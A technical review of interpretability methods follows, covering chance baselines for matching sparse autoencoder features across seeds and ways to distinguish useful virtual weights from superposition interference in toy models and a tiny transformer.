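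Random baselines also work for measures other than cosine similarity. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares features by the three patient variables that each mainly represents. Across seeds, 77% of matched pairs shared at least two variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. The paper also reports a mean decoder overlap of 0.724, which is harder to judge without its chance level. The same is true of the mean matched overlap of about 0.35 in *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations. An overlap of 0.35 would be only slightly above chance for 2,048 directions in 128 dimensions, but more than twice chance for 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions.

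### The 0.7 threshold

Many studies count matched features instead of averaging overlaps, usually treating a pair as a match if its overlap is at least 0.7. In a language model's activation space, this threshold is far above the level expected under the isotropic null. For Paulo and Belrose's Pythia-160M SAEs, with 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, the median best match under that null is 0.15, and only 1% of unrelated directions would have a best match above 0.18. A best match between 0.18 and 0.7 is therefore unlikely under the isotropic null, but these studies don't count it as a match.

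Some pairs in that range seem to represent different things. In one of Paulo and Belrose's selected pairs, which had an overlap of 0.27, one feature responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and the other to punctuation and short connecting words. Such features could overlap because both concern common function words, or because the decoder directions crowd into part of the space. So an overlap can beat chance without showing that two SAEs have found the same feature.

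Even a cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose threshold for treating two directions as the same. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two perpendicular directions can both match a third. This could matter when researchers merge dictionaries from many seeds and remove duplicates, because the result may depend on which direction they keep first.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run one-to-one matching separately on the encoder vectors and the decoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with overlaps above 0.7. By this rule, two Pythia-160M SAEs shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training for longer increased the overlap between seeds, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it.

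At this threshold, the matching rule makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matches with MCS as with the Hungarian algorithm. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that the sets of matched features under the two rules were about 98% the same. This makes sense because a very close partner is usually the best choice under either rule, whereas a chance-level partner has many alternatives that are nearly as close.

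The choice of features to count can matter much more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The mean best match among live features rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7, and the share with a match above 0.7 rose from just under 10% to about 50%. But the penalty also killed most features, reducing the number of live ones from 16,384 to 1,699 in the setting for which the paper gives counts. The number of live features with a match above 0.7 may therefore have fallen, from perhaps 1,600 to about 850. Under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, the number rose from fewer than 330 to about 600.

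Chance explains little of the change, since the expected best match is 0.16 to 0.18 for both dictionary sizes. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary. They did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features to test this.

### Shared starting points and dependent pairs

A random baseline for seed agreement assumes that the two dictionaries were initialized independently. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope was initialized with the same seed. They warn that an earlier study, which matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, probably succeeded partly because of this shared seed.

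Two SAEs that share a starting point can have similar decoder directions even if training adds no agreement. Suppose each direction ends training with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point, the limit that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* imposed on its soft-frozen decoders. If the two SAEs move away from the start in unrelated directions, corresponding decoder directions will overlap by about $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. With a cosine of 0.84 to the start, the overlap passes the 0.7 threshold for a match. It is a warning sign if matched features often have the same position in both dictionaries, because positions are arbitrary when the starting points are independent.

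Researchers sometimes deliberately start one SAE from another. To follow features while a model is fine-tuned, they can train an SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous one. The directions then move partly because the model changed and partly because the SAE trained for longer. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous set of data and code, separates these effects by retraining the original SAE in the same way on activations from the unchanged model. Movement in that control comes only from retraining, so it is a much better baseline for drift than random directions.

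Comparisons between seeds also provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. Nine SAEs form 36 pairs, but an unusual SAE affects eight of them. If each pair's score is an overall mean plus a contribution from each of its two SAEs, treating the 36 scores as independent makes the standard error of their average about three times too small. A simple remedy is to resample whole seeds instead of pairs. Delisle and Tan resampled seeds and evaluation articles together in a ten-seed replication on GPT-2, and their main result held.

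Gerasimov and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing many SAEs with a single one. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and took one as the anchor. For each anchor feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a direction that overlapped with it by at least 0.7. Once the anchor is fixed, the 95 comparisons for any given feature are independent. The share of SAEs with a match therefore estimates the probability that the feature reappears in a new run, with a standard error of at most about 0.05.

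On average, features reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on activation size had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed activations less well. All 96 SAEs saw the same data in the same order, so the experiment measures only the effect of the starting weights. Different data could lower the agreement.

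### Unstable features and reproducible subspaces

Unstable directions might still span the same subspace across seeds, even if they don't match individually. This could happen if a group of features uses only a small part of the space and different SAEs divide that part in different ways.

Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for this. Unstable features had an effective rank of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Part of this gap arises because there are fewer unstable features, and a smaller set of directions has a lower effective rank even when the directions are random. The main axes of one SAE's unstable features also captured the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as those SAEs' own axes did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another.

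They also built an artificial example in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a shared plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This supports the idea that crowded features are harder to recover individually, but being confined to a plane can't fully explain the low rate. In a plane, a random direction is within 46 degrees of a given one about 25% of the time, and the closest of 20 random directions almost always is. If the SAEs had placed 20 random directions in the plane, nearly all of them would have counted as matches. The SAEs probably used fewer directions there or mixed them with other features.

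Agreement between subspaces also needs a null model, because two large subspaces overlap a lot even if they are unrelated. Delisle and Tan measure this agreement with principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors orthogonal to those already used. The score is the mean squared cosine of these angles, so identical subspaces score 1.

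To find the chance level, let $P$ and $Q$ be the matrices that project onto subspaces of dimension $p$ and $q$ in a $d$-dimensional space. The squared cosines add up to $\operatorname{tr}(PQ)$. If the second subspace is random, every direction is equally likely to lie in it, so the average of $Q$ is $q/d$ times the identity matrix and the expected sum is $pq/d$. There are $\min(p,q)$ angles, which gives an expected score of

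$$\frac{pq/d}{\min(p,q)} = \frac{\max(p,q)}{d}.$$

Delisle and Tan applied this to features unusually aligned with each model's dominant axis. The last column of the table is corrected for chance in the same way as MMCS.

| Model | Dimensions | Subspace dimension | Agreement | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 318 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
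| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |

After the correction, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B have nearly equal scores. GPT-2's raw score is far higher, but its subspaces have 455 dimensions, more than half of the model's space, and two random subspaces of that size would get most of that score. As a multiple of chance, Pythia-6.9B's score is higher, at 9.4 compared with 1.15 for GPT-2, but this comparison is also misleading because GPT-2 could not score above 1.7 times chance.

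All five scores are above isotropic chance by much more than random variation could explain. For GPT-2, the score for random subspaces of this size has a standard deviation of less than 0.001. The features were selected for their alignment with a common axis, which makes the subspaces overlap somewhat, but one shared direction among 114 would add only about 0.009 to Pythia-6.9B's score. A more serious possibility is that the SAEs' directions are all concentrated in the dimensions where activations vary most. Two unrelated sets of features would then span similar subspaces and score above isotropic chance. To measure how much of the excess comes from this concentration, one could draw random feature sets of the same size from each dictionary and compare their subspaces.

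## How can a real connection between features be told from interference?

When directions overlap, features become connected even if the model has no use for the connection. Suppose a later feature detects feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the residual stream with $\mathbf{d}_i$. If the decoder direction of another feature, $k$, overlaps with $\mathbf{d}_i$ by 0.2, then $k$ also adds 0.2 to the later feature's input whenever it is active at strength 1. The virtual weight from $k$ is 0.2, whether or not $k$ has anything to do with the later feature. Anyone reading a model's connections from its weights has to separate interference weights like this one from the useful connections.

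### The size of chance virtual weights

The virtual weight $v_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the earlier feature's decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the later feature's encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_j$, multiplied by their lengths. For random directions, it therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_j\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Longer vectors produce larger virtual weights by chance, so ranking pairs by magnitude partly ranks them by vector length. For example, two pairs of transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B, where $\sqrt{d} = 48$, might have virtual weights of 0.15 and 0.5. In pair A, with the weight of 0.15, both vectors have length 1. In pair B, the decoder vector has length 2 and the encoder vector has length 6. Pair B ranks higher, but its chance standard deviation is $12/48 = 0.25$, so its weight is only two standard deviations above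 zero. About one random pair in 44 would reach two standard deviations. Pair A's weight is 7.2 standard deviations above zero, and fewer than one random pair in a trillion would reach that.

The lengths are also partly arbitrary, because doubling a feature's decoder vector while halving its encoder vector and constant leaves the feature's output unchanged. This rescaling doubles every virtual weight out of the feature and halves every virtual weight into it.

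In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can have several decoder vectors, so Ameisen and colleagues calculate the virtual weight between two features from the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors that come before the later feature. Ten decoder vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 10 if they all point the same way, or about 3.2 if they are all at right angles to each other. Virtual weights that arise by chance therefore tend to be larger between features that are many layers apart.

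Dividing by the lengths corrects for both problems, but not for vectors crowding into the same dimensions. A covariance-matched null accounts for this by replacing $1/d$ with $\operatorname{tr}(M_D M_E)$, where $M_D$ is the average of $\mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^{\top}$ over the decoder directions and $M_E$ is the same average for encoder vectors scaled to length one. The trace can be larger than $1/d$ if both kinds of vector crowd into the same dimensions, or smaller if they mostly use different ones.

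A virtual weight can be interference even when it is far above its chance scale. In 2,304 dimensions, the weight of 0.2 in the opening example is almost ten standard deviations from zero, whether or not the connection helps the model.

### A toy model where the real weights are known

To study the difference directly, Olah and colleagues used a network with a task so simple that they knew which connections it needed. The network compresses a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{x}$ with a matrix $W$ and expands it again with the transpose of $W$:

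$$\mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

Elhage, Hume and colleagues used this network to study how features share space. It can also be seen as a simple circuit that copies each feature to the output. The matrix $U = W^{\top}W$ then contains the virtual weights, and $U_{ij}$ is the dot product of the directions for features $i$ and $j$. Perfect copying needs ones on the diagonal of $U$ and zeros everywhere else.

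Their first version has 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature present 2% of the time. Of the 10,000 virtual weights, 100 are useful and 9,900 connect different features. If the directions have length one, the Welch bound implies that the squares of those 9,900 weights sum to at least 400, compared with 100 for the useful ones, so most of the total squared weight is interference. The useful weights are still easy to find by size, because each is 1, while the largest of the others would typically be about 0.7 even if the directions were random.

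When the researchers deliberately stopped training early, the histogram of weights looked more like the histograms of weights from features to next-token scores in Anthropic's 2023 dictionary learning paper, which Nanda replicated. In fully trained toy models, by contrast, when each feature was present only 0.1% of the time, the interference weights had no neat geometric pattern but did not exceed a certain size. A null model with random directions has no such limit, so it could predict too many large interference weights.

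Correlations between features matter too. Another version used two sets of 100 features and never activated features from both sets at once. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because interference between features that never occur together doesn't hurt the network's performance. The largest weights in a model may therefore connect features that are never active together.

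### Two definitions of interference

The toy study defines interference in two ways. One compares each observed weight with an ideal weight, which is roughly the value it would have if the network didn't have to squeeze its features through a small space:

$$U_{ij} = U_{ij}^{\text{ideal}} + U_{ij}^{\text{interference}}.$$

The other definition uses the effect on the loss. It sets one virtual weight to zero, leaves the rest alone, and measures the change:

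$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{model without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{model}).$$

Under the loss-based definition, a weight is real if removing it makes the loss clearly worse, and interference if removing it makes little difference or improves the loss. Each weight is therefore either entirely real or entirely interference, whereas the ideal-weight definition can split one weight into both. For example, if an ideal weight of 1 shrinks to 0.8 in the trained network, the difference of −0.2 is interference under the ideal-weight definition, but the whole weight would probably be real under the loss-based definition.

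The earlier pentagon of five features in a plane shows how the loss-based definition works. The corners are numbered from 1 to 5 in order, so feature 2 has neighbours 1 and 3. In this example, the features occur independently, equally often and always at strength 1. The bias is −0.31, just enough to cancel a false reading from one neighbour. The weight from feature 1 to feature 2 is 0.31, and its ideal value is 0.

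- If only feature 1 is on, the bias cancels the false reading, so removing the weight changes nothing.
- If features 1 and 3 are on, the output for feature 2 is 0.31 when it should be 0. Removing the weight would correct it.
- If features 1 and 2 are on, the weight happens to cancel the bias, and the output for feature 2 is exactly 1. Removing the weight would reduce it to 0.69.

The weight does as much harm when features 1 and 3 are on as it does good when features 1 and 2 are on, and the two cases are equally common. So it has no average effect on the squared error unless three or more features are on at once. The weight from feature 4 to feature 2, which is −0.81, is harmful because it erases feature 2 from the output when both features are on. Both weights are interference under either definition, but only the second is worth removing.

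Neither definition is practical for a large model. A dictionary of 10 million features has about 100 trillion ordered pairs, too many to store and optimise a full matrix of ideal weights or to remove the weights one at a time. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a small number of weights in a real model and using the results to judge scores that are easier to compute.

Another problem with the ideal-weight definition is that training the expanded model to find those weights could change the features, or add connections that the original model did not even approximately represent. The researchers suggest learning only which existing virtual weights to keep, with a small penalty for each one kept.

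Another idea is to recover the ideal weights mathematically, as compressed sensing recovers a sparse signal from a few measurements. This would require the compressed weights to be a linear function of the ideal ones, and the toy study gives a case where they are not. In that case, a network must double two features that share one dimension. It can point them in opposite directions and double both with a single weight of 2, whereas adding the contributions of the two ideal weights would give 4.

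### Using a second model as the null

Olah and colleagues also trained a second copy of the toy model with a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sampled data. They plotted each virtual weight in one model against the same weight in the other. In the undertrained models, the interference weights were independent between the two copies, while the real weights were clearly positive in both.

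This gives an empirical null. The second model shows what interference looks like under the same task and architecture, so we don't have to assume that its directions are random. If a weight is the sum of a shared part $s$ and an independent part $n$ in each model, the correlation between the two models is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)+\operatorname{Var}(n)}.$$

For 100 random unit vectors in 20 dimensions, $r$ would be about 0.17, because interference weights far outnumber the 100 real weights. The overall correlation can therefore be low even when the real weights agree perfectly.

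Requiring a virtual weight to be large in both models removes most false positives. If the directions were random, about 180 of the 4,950 pairs of different features would have a virtual weight above 0.4 in each model, but only about six would in both.

The method depends on interference being independent between the two models. When Olah and colleagues trained the toy models fully, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still did not, but the interference became more structured. They also found it tricky to design a harder version of the task in which two models learned different arrangements of features. If both models learn the same arrangement, their interference weights agree too, and the comparison can't separate them from real weights.

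Some evidence suggests that language models share interference. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) identified counterintuitive interference patterns shared by two small models and designed interventions based on them, which also worked on larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The study examined interference between features, not virtual weights, but its results make agreement between two language models weaker evidence that a connection is useful.

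Applying the comparison to language models also requires matching features between the models. The toy model doesn't need this step because feature 7 is the same feature in both copies. A wrong match would make a real connection look like interference.

### When real weights are no larger than interference

Real connections in a language model are not all the same size. In Anthropic's 2023 paper, a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) had real and interference weights of similar sizes. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a more complicated task:

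$$\mathbf{y} = \text{ReLU}(A\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v}), \qquad \mathbf{y}' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}).$$

The network learns to approximate $\mathbf{y}$ with $\mathbf{y}'$, and its virtual weights are the entries of $W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$. The experiment uses 128 features in 16 dimensions. Each feature is present 30% of the time, and every entry of $\mathbf{v}$ is −0.1. The matrix $A$ is zero except in eight blocks along its diagonal, where 10% of the entries are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the rest are zero. If the blocks are the same size, $A$ has about 205 nonzero weights out of 16,384, many of them small.

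In this model the two kinds of weight overlap in size, so no cut-off separates them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the real weights are uniform between 0 and 1, as in $A$, and that superposition adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight. About 164 real weights and 368 interference weights would exceed a cut-off of 0.2. Precision, the share of weights above the cut-off that are real, would be 31%, and recall, the share of real weights that are above the cut-off, would be 80%. Raising the cut-off to 0.3 would increase precision to 87% but reduce recall to 70%.

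The toy study tested four cheap scores that might do better than a simple cut-off on size, or at least as well:

- The size of the virtual weight.
- Its expected attribution, which is its average effect on the later feature.
- Its target-weighted attribution, which gives more weight to effects on features that are strongly active.
- Its frequency, or how often it has any effect.

The researchers included the actual loss effect $\Delta L$ as an ideal score for comparison and counted a weight as real if $\Delta L$ was above 0.0001. They first plotted precision against recall, but argued that recall is the wrong target because some real weights matter far more than others. They replaced recall with loss gain, the sum of $\Delta L$ over the accepted weights, and found the results much more promising.

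The invented example shows why this can happen. If a weight's value to the model is proportional to its square, the 30% of real weights below 0.3 have less than 3% of the total value, so losing them hardly matters. But loss gain adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and the combined effect of removing thousands of weights could be quite different from that sum. In the pentagon, for example, a weight was useful only because it cancelled the bias, and its effect would change if the bias or other weights changed.

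The researchers describe the study as very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like a few minutes of early results at a lab meeting. The study shows that interference weights can reproduce the patterns seen in a language model. It is much weaker evidence about which score would work best in a language model, because real features are correlated and an SAE or transcoder recovers them imperfectly.

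### Weighting by coactivation

Expected attribution had already appeared in *Circuit Tracing*. Ameisen and colleagues call it expected residual attribution (ERA), and Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed it. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the earlier and later features, then

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 when the later feature is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the earlier feature's average direct contribution over all tokens, counting only tokens where the later feature is active. The target-weighted version, TWERA, weights each token by how active the later feature is:

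$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

One reason to prefer this weighting is that weak activations often have mixed meanings. Suppose an earlier feature is active at strength 5 on 20 of 1,000 tokens, and each of four later features has strength 4 whenever it is active.

| Later feature | Virtual weight | Tokens active with the earlier feature | Tokens active without it | ERA | TWERA |
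|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.12 | 20 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.60 |

Feature A has by far the largest virtual weight, but it is never active with the earlier feature, so both its scores are zero. C has a low ERA because it is rare, and the highest TWERA because the earlier feature is always active when C is. D scores higher than B on both measures despite its smaller virtual weight, because it is active with the earlier feature more often.

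Ameisen and colleagues show the problem with a feature in an 18-layer research model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee. This is one chosen example, and the researchers judged by eye which connections made sense.

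*Circuit Tracing* also reports a test of 1,000 features sampled from an 18-layer model, which checked which of their connections were ever used in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive virtual weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that were never active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, but *Circuit Tracing* reports it for the 18-layer model.

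The paper describes this evidence as suggestive, since the sample could have missed the tokens on which a connection matters. Most features fire very rarely. In the largest dictionary for this model, with 10 million features and 88 active per token, the average feature fires about once in 114,000 tokens. Two unrelated features at that rate would be expected to fire together only 0.01 times in 150 million tokens, so a count of zero is normal for them. A count of zero is still evidence against a useful positive connection, because if the earlier feature led the later one to fire even 1% of the time, we would expect about 13 coincidences.

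For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues reduced interference by restricting the features instead of reweighting the connections. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten. Most virtual weights between these features were easy to interpret. Features that detect one of the numbers connect to features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, which in turn connect to features for properties of the answer, such as a final digit of 5. Restricting the features also leaves far fewer pairs that could have a large weight by chance. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these sums, which gives about 4.3 million pairs, compared with 50 trillion for the full dictionary.

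TWERA has also given sensible results in Haiku, where tracing its strongest links back from a general feature for harmful requests leads to features for particular kinds of harm.

Both scores handle inhibition badly. If a negative weight always switches the later feature off, the two features are never active together and the score is zero, the same as for an unused connection. The scores also leave out any influence that passes through attention.

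Ameisen and colleagues found a more basic problem with TWERA, which is that many extremely small virtual weights get high scores. Two features may be active together because the same text triggers both, even if the direct connection between them is negligible. Comparing TWERA with chance does not help. If we hold the coactivation statistics fixed and draw the directions at random, the chance standard deviation of TWERA is

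$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_j\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Dividing a TWERA score by this cancels the coactivation factor and leaves the virtual weight divided by its own chance scale. A high TWERA therefore adds no evidence against chance beyond the virtual weight itself. It is better seen as an estimate of how much a connection is used, which is why *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats ERA and TWERA as proxies for effectiveness.

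### Selecting weights without a dataset

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that TWERA often differs greatly from the raw virtual weights, which makes it sensitive to the dataset. For example, if the sample contained no Hebrew, every connection that the model uses only for Hebrew would score zero.

Some dependence on data is unavoidable because the loss-based definition of interference also depends on data. A connection may be useless on ordinary text but matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Still, the objection to relying on data is valid when the sample is small or doesn't represent the text the model will run on.

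Their alternative, WeightLens, uses the weights to propose which tokens activate a transcoder feature and then checks the proposals by running the model. It assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. To measure this it uses a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a weight exceeds the mean of the weights in its group. The method works from the earliest layer to the latest:

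1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and keep tokens with outlying weights. The cut-off is a z-score of 4 for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.
2. Calculate the virtual weights from features in earlier layers, keep those with a z-score above 3, and add the tokens that describe those features to the list.
3. Run the model on the candidate tokens and discard any that don't activate the feature.

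The z-score compares weights into the same feature, so the length of that feature's encoder vector cancels out. Earlier features with long decoder vectors can still look like outliers, because the z-score doesn't correct for decoder length. Because it uses the observed standard deviation, the z-score also accounts for crowded dimensions, unlike the isotropic null.

The check in step 3 is essential because the cut-offs alone would let some chance connections through. If the weights were normally distributed, a z-score cut-off of 4.5 would admit about one of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens per feature by chance, and a cut-off of 3 would admit about 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer.

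Golimblevskaia and colleagues used WeightLens to obtain validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. They tested about 250 features per layer in Gemma, using a language model as the judge. WeightLens descriptions were generally clearer than those based on a feature's strongest activations, and inputs written from them activated the features more reliably. But the features were more likely to activate on text that didn't fit the WeightLens description, probably because many features depend on context. Features without a validated description were also hard to describe from their activations, so the failures may be partly due to the features rather than the method.

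WeightLens gives better evidence about tokens than about individual connections. Suppose an earlier feature for "dog" has a large virtual weight to a later feature, and the token "dog" activates the later feature. The activation could still have come through attention or a different earlier feature. If the token does not activate the later feature, the connection may still be real but useful only in certain contexts, which a test on single tokens cannot detect.

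## What did tests of virtual weights in a trained model find?

Unlike with the toy models, we don't know in advance which connections a language model needs, but we can remove virtual weights and measure the effect. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a transformer small enough to calculate every virtual weight. Most weights had almost no effect and some large ones were harmful, but tens of millions of helpful weights remained, too many for anyone to read.

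### A model small enough to expand

The transformer has one layer, about 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It has an MLP with 1,024 neurons and four attention heads, each with its own rule for moving information between tokens. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

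Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, by an amount that depends on the text. This model doesn't, so each direct connection is a fixed product of matrices. The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP, which let them describe the whole model through connections between tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and logits. A logit is the model's score for one candidate next token, and the softmax function turns the 4,096 logits into probabilities.

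The 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions make 5,120 possible inputs, which the study groups together as "tokens" in naming its six families of weights:

| Family | What each weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or position to a candidate next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→Features | The current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
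| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to a candidate next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | A token or position that a head attends to, and a candidate next token | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | A token or position that a head attends to, and a transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| QK | Two tokens or positions, through how strongly one attends to the other | 104.9 million |

The last three families are the largest because each head has its own set of weights.

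There are 331,350,016 virtual weights, about 115 times the number of parameters. They can't vary independently, because they all come from the same 2.9 million parameters. Changing the vector for one token changes thousands of virtual weights. The expanded model reproduces the original's predictions exactly if one adds the transcoder's error back to the logits.

### Effectiveness

A virtual weight is effective if removing it changes the model's probabilities for the next token. The researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Its unit is the nat, as is that of the model's loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

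Consider a weight $w$ into the logit of token $j$. When its source has activation $s$, the weight adds $sw$ to that logit. Softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, so removing the weight multiplies token $j$'s share by $e^{-sw}$ and the total of all the shares by

$$r = 1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-sw}),$$

where $p_j$ is the original probability of token $j$. Its new probability is $p_j e^{-sw}/r$, and every other probability becomes $1/r$ times what it was. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is then

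$$D = p_j\,(sw + \ln r) + (1-p_j)\ln r = p_j\,sw + \ln r .$$

For small $sw$, expanding $\ln r$ to second order gives $-p_j\,sw + \tfrac{1}{2}p_j(1-p_j)(sw)^2$. The first part cancels, and averaging the rest over the text gives the measure that the study uses:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

The researchers call it Fisher effectiveness, because $p_j(1-p_j)$ comes from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the logits. The average does not involve $w$, so they could accumulate it for every source and target in a single pass over about 537 million tokens.

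A large weight can have little effect if the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is small. If $sw = 1$ and the target has probability 0.5, the effect is 0.125 nats (the exact divergence is 0.120). If other paths through the model have pushed the target's probability down to 0.001, the effect is only 0.0005 nats. The weight would have to be about 16 times larger to have the same effect as it does at probability 0.5.

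To calculate the effectiveness of a weight into a transcoder feature, the researchers work out how much the feature's activation would change without the weight, then trace that change to the logits. Suppose a feature fires only when its input exceeds 1, and its input is 0.5, including −2 from one weight. Without that weight, the input would be 2.5 and the feature would fire. The weight is effective because it keeps the feature off, which ERA and TWERA miss. The researchers found that effectiveness and expected attribution give similar values, but the version of expected attribution they compared already corrected for this effect.

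### Helpfulness

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is the loss effect $\Delta L$ from the toy study, which is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. It is negative if the weight is harmful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong claims about a feature's role require intervening on the feature and measuring the change in behaviour, and helpfulness applies this test to a single weight.

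For a weight into logit $j$, the change in loss on one token is

$$\Delta\ell = \ln r + sw\,y,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the next token really is $j$ and 0 otherwise. Substituting $\ln r = D - p_j\,sw$ from the previous calculation and averaging gives

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}[D] + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,(y - p_j)\big].$$

The first term is the exact version of effectiveness and is never negative. The second term depends on whether token $j$ follows this source more or less often than the model predicts. A positive weight can be harmful only if the model overestimates the probability of its target when the source is active.

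The average in the second term is minus the slope of the loss with respect to $w$, which suggests where harmful weights come from. If training could adjust each virtual weight separately, it would bring every slope to zero, and no weight into a logit would be harmful on the training data. But the 331 million virtual weights share 2.9 million parameters, so an adjustment that improves one weight can make others worse. Training also stopped while this model's loss was still falling, which could have left some slopes above or below zero. Some of the harmful weights might disappear with more training.

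The same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether its helpfulness is positive or negative. Calculating helpfulness takes little computation for weights into logits, thanks to the formula, but a lot for the other families. The researchers therefore measured it only for selected weights, each with a 95% confidence interval.

### The largest weight from "IN"

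The study's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the correct next token is "E". The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" has the highest total score because all three paths score it fairly high.

The largest Tokens→Logits weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Because $y$ is always zero, removing the weight changes the loss by $\ln r$, which is negative for any positive weight, so removal improves the prediction every time "IN" occurs. In a hypothetical case where the weight is 3 and "utions" has probability 0.0001, removing the weight would lower the loss by about 0.0001 nats. The actual weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths keep the probability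 of "utions" low.

This weight is good evidence of interference. Every "IN" in the training data pushed it down, yet it ended up larger than any other Tokens→Logits weight from that token. The vectors for "IN" and "utions" must also serve thousands of other connections, which probably explains their large dot product. A badly learned feature can't explain the weight, because it connects two tokens and does not involve the transcoder.

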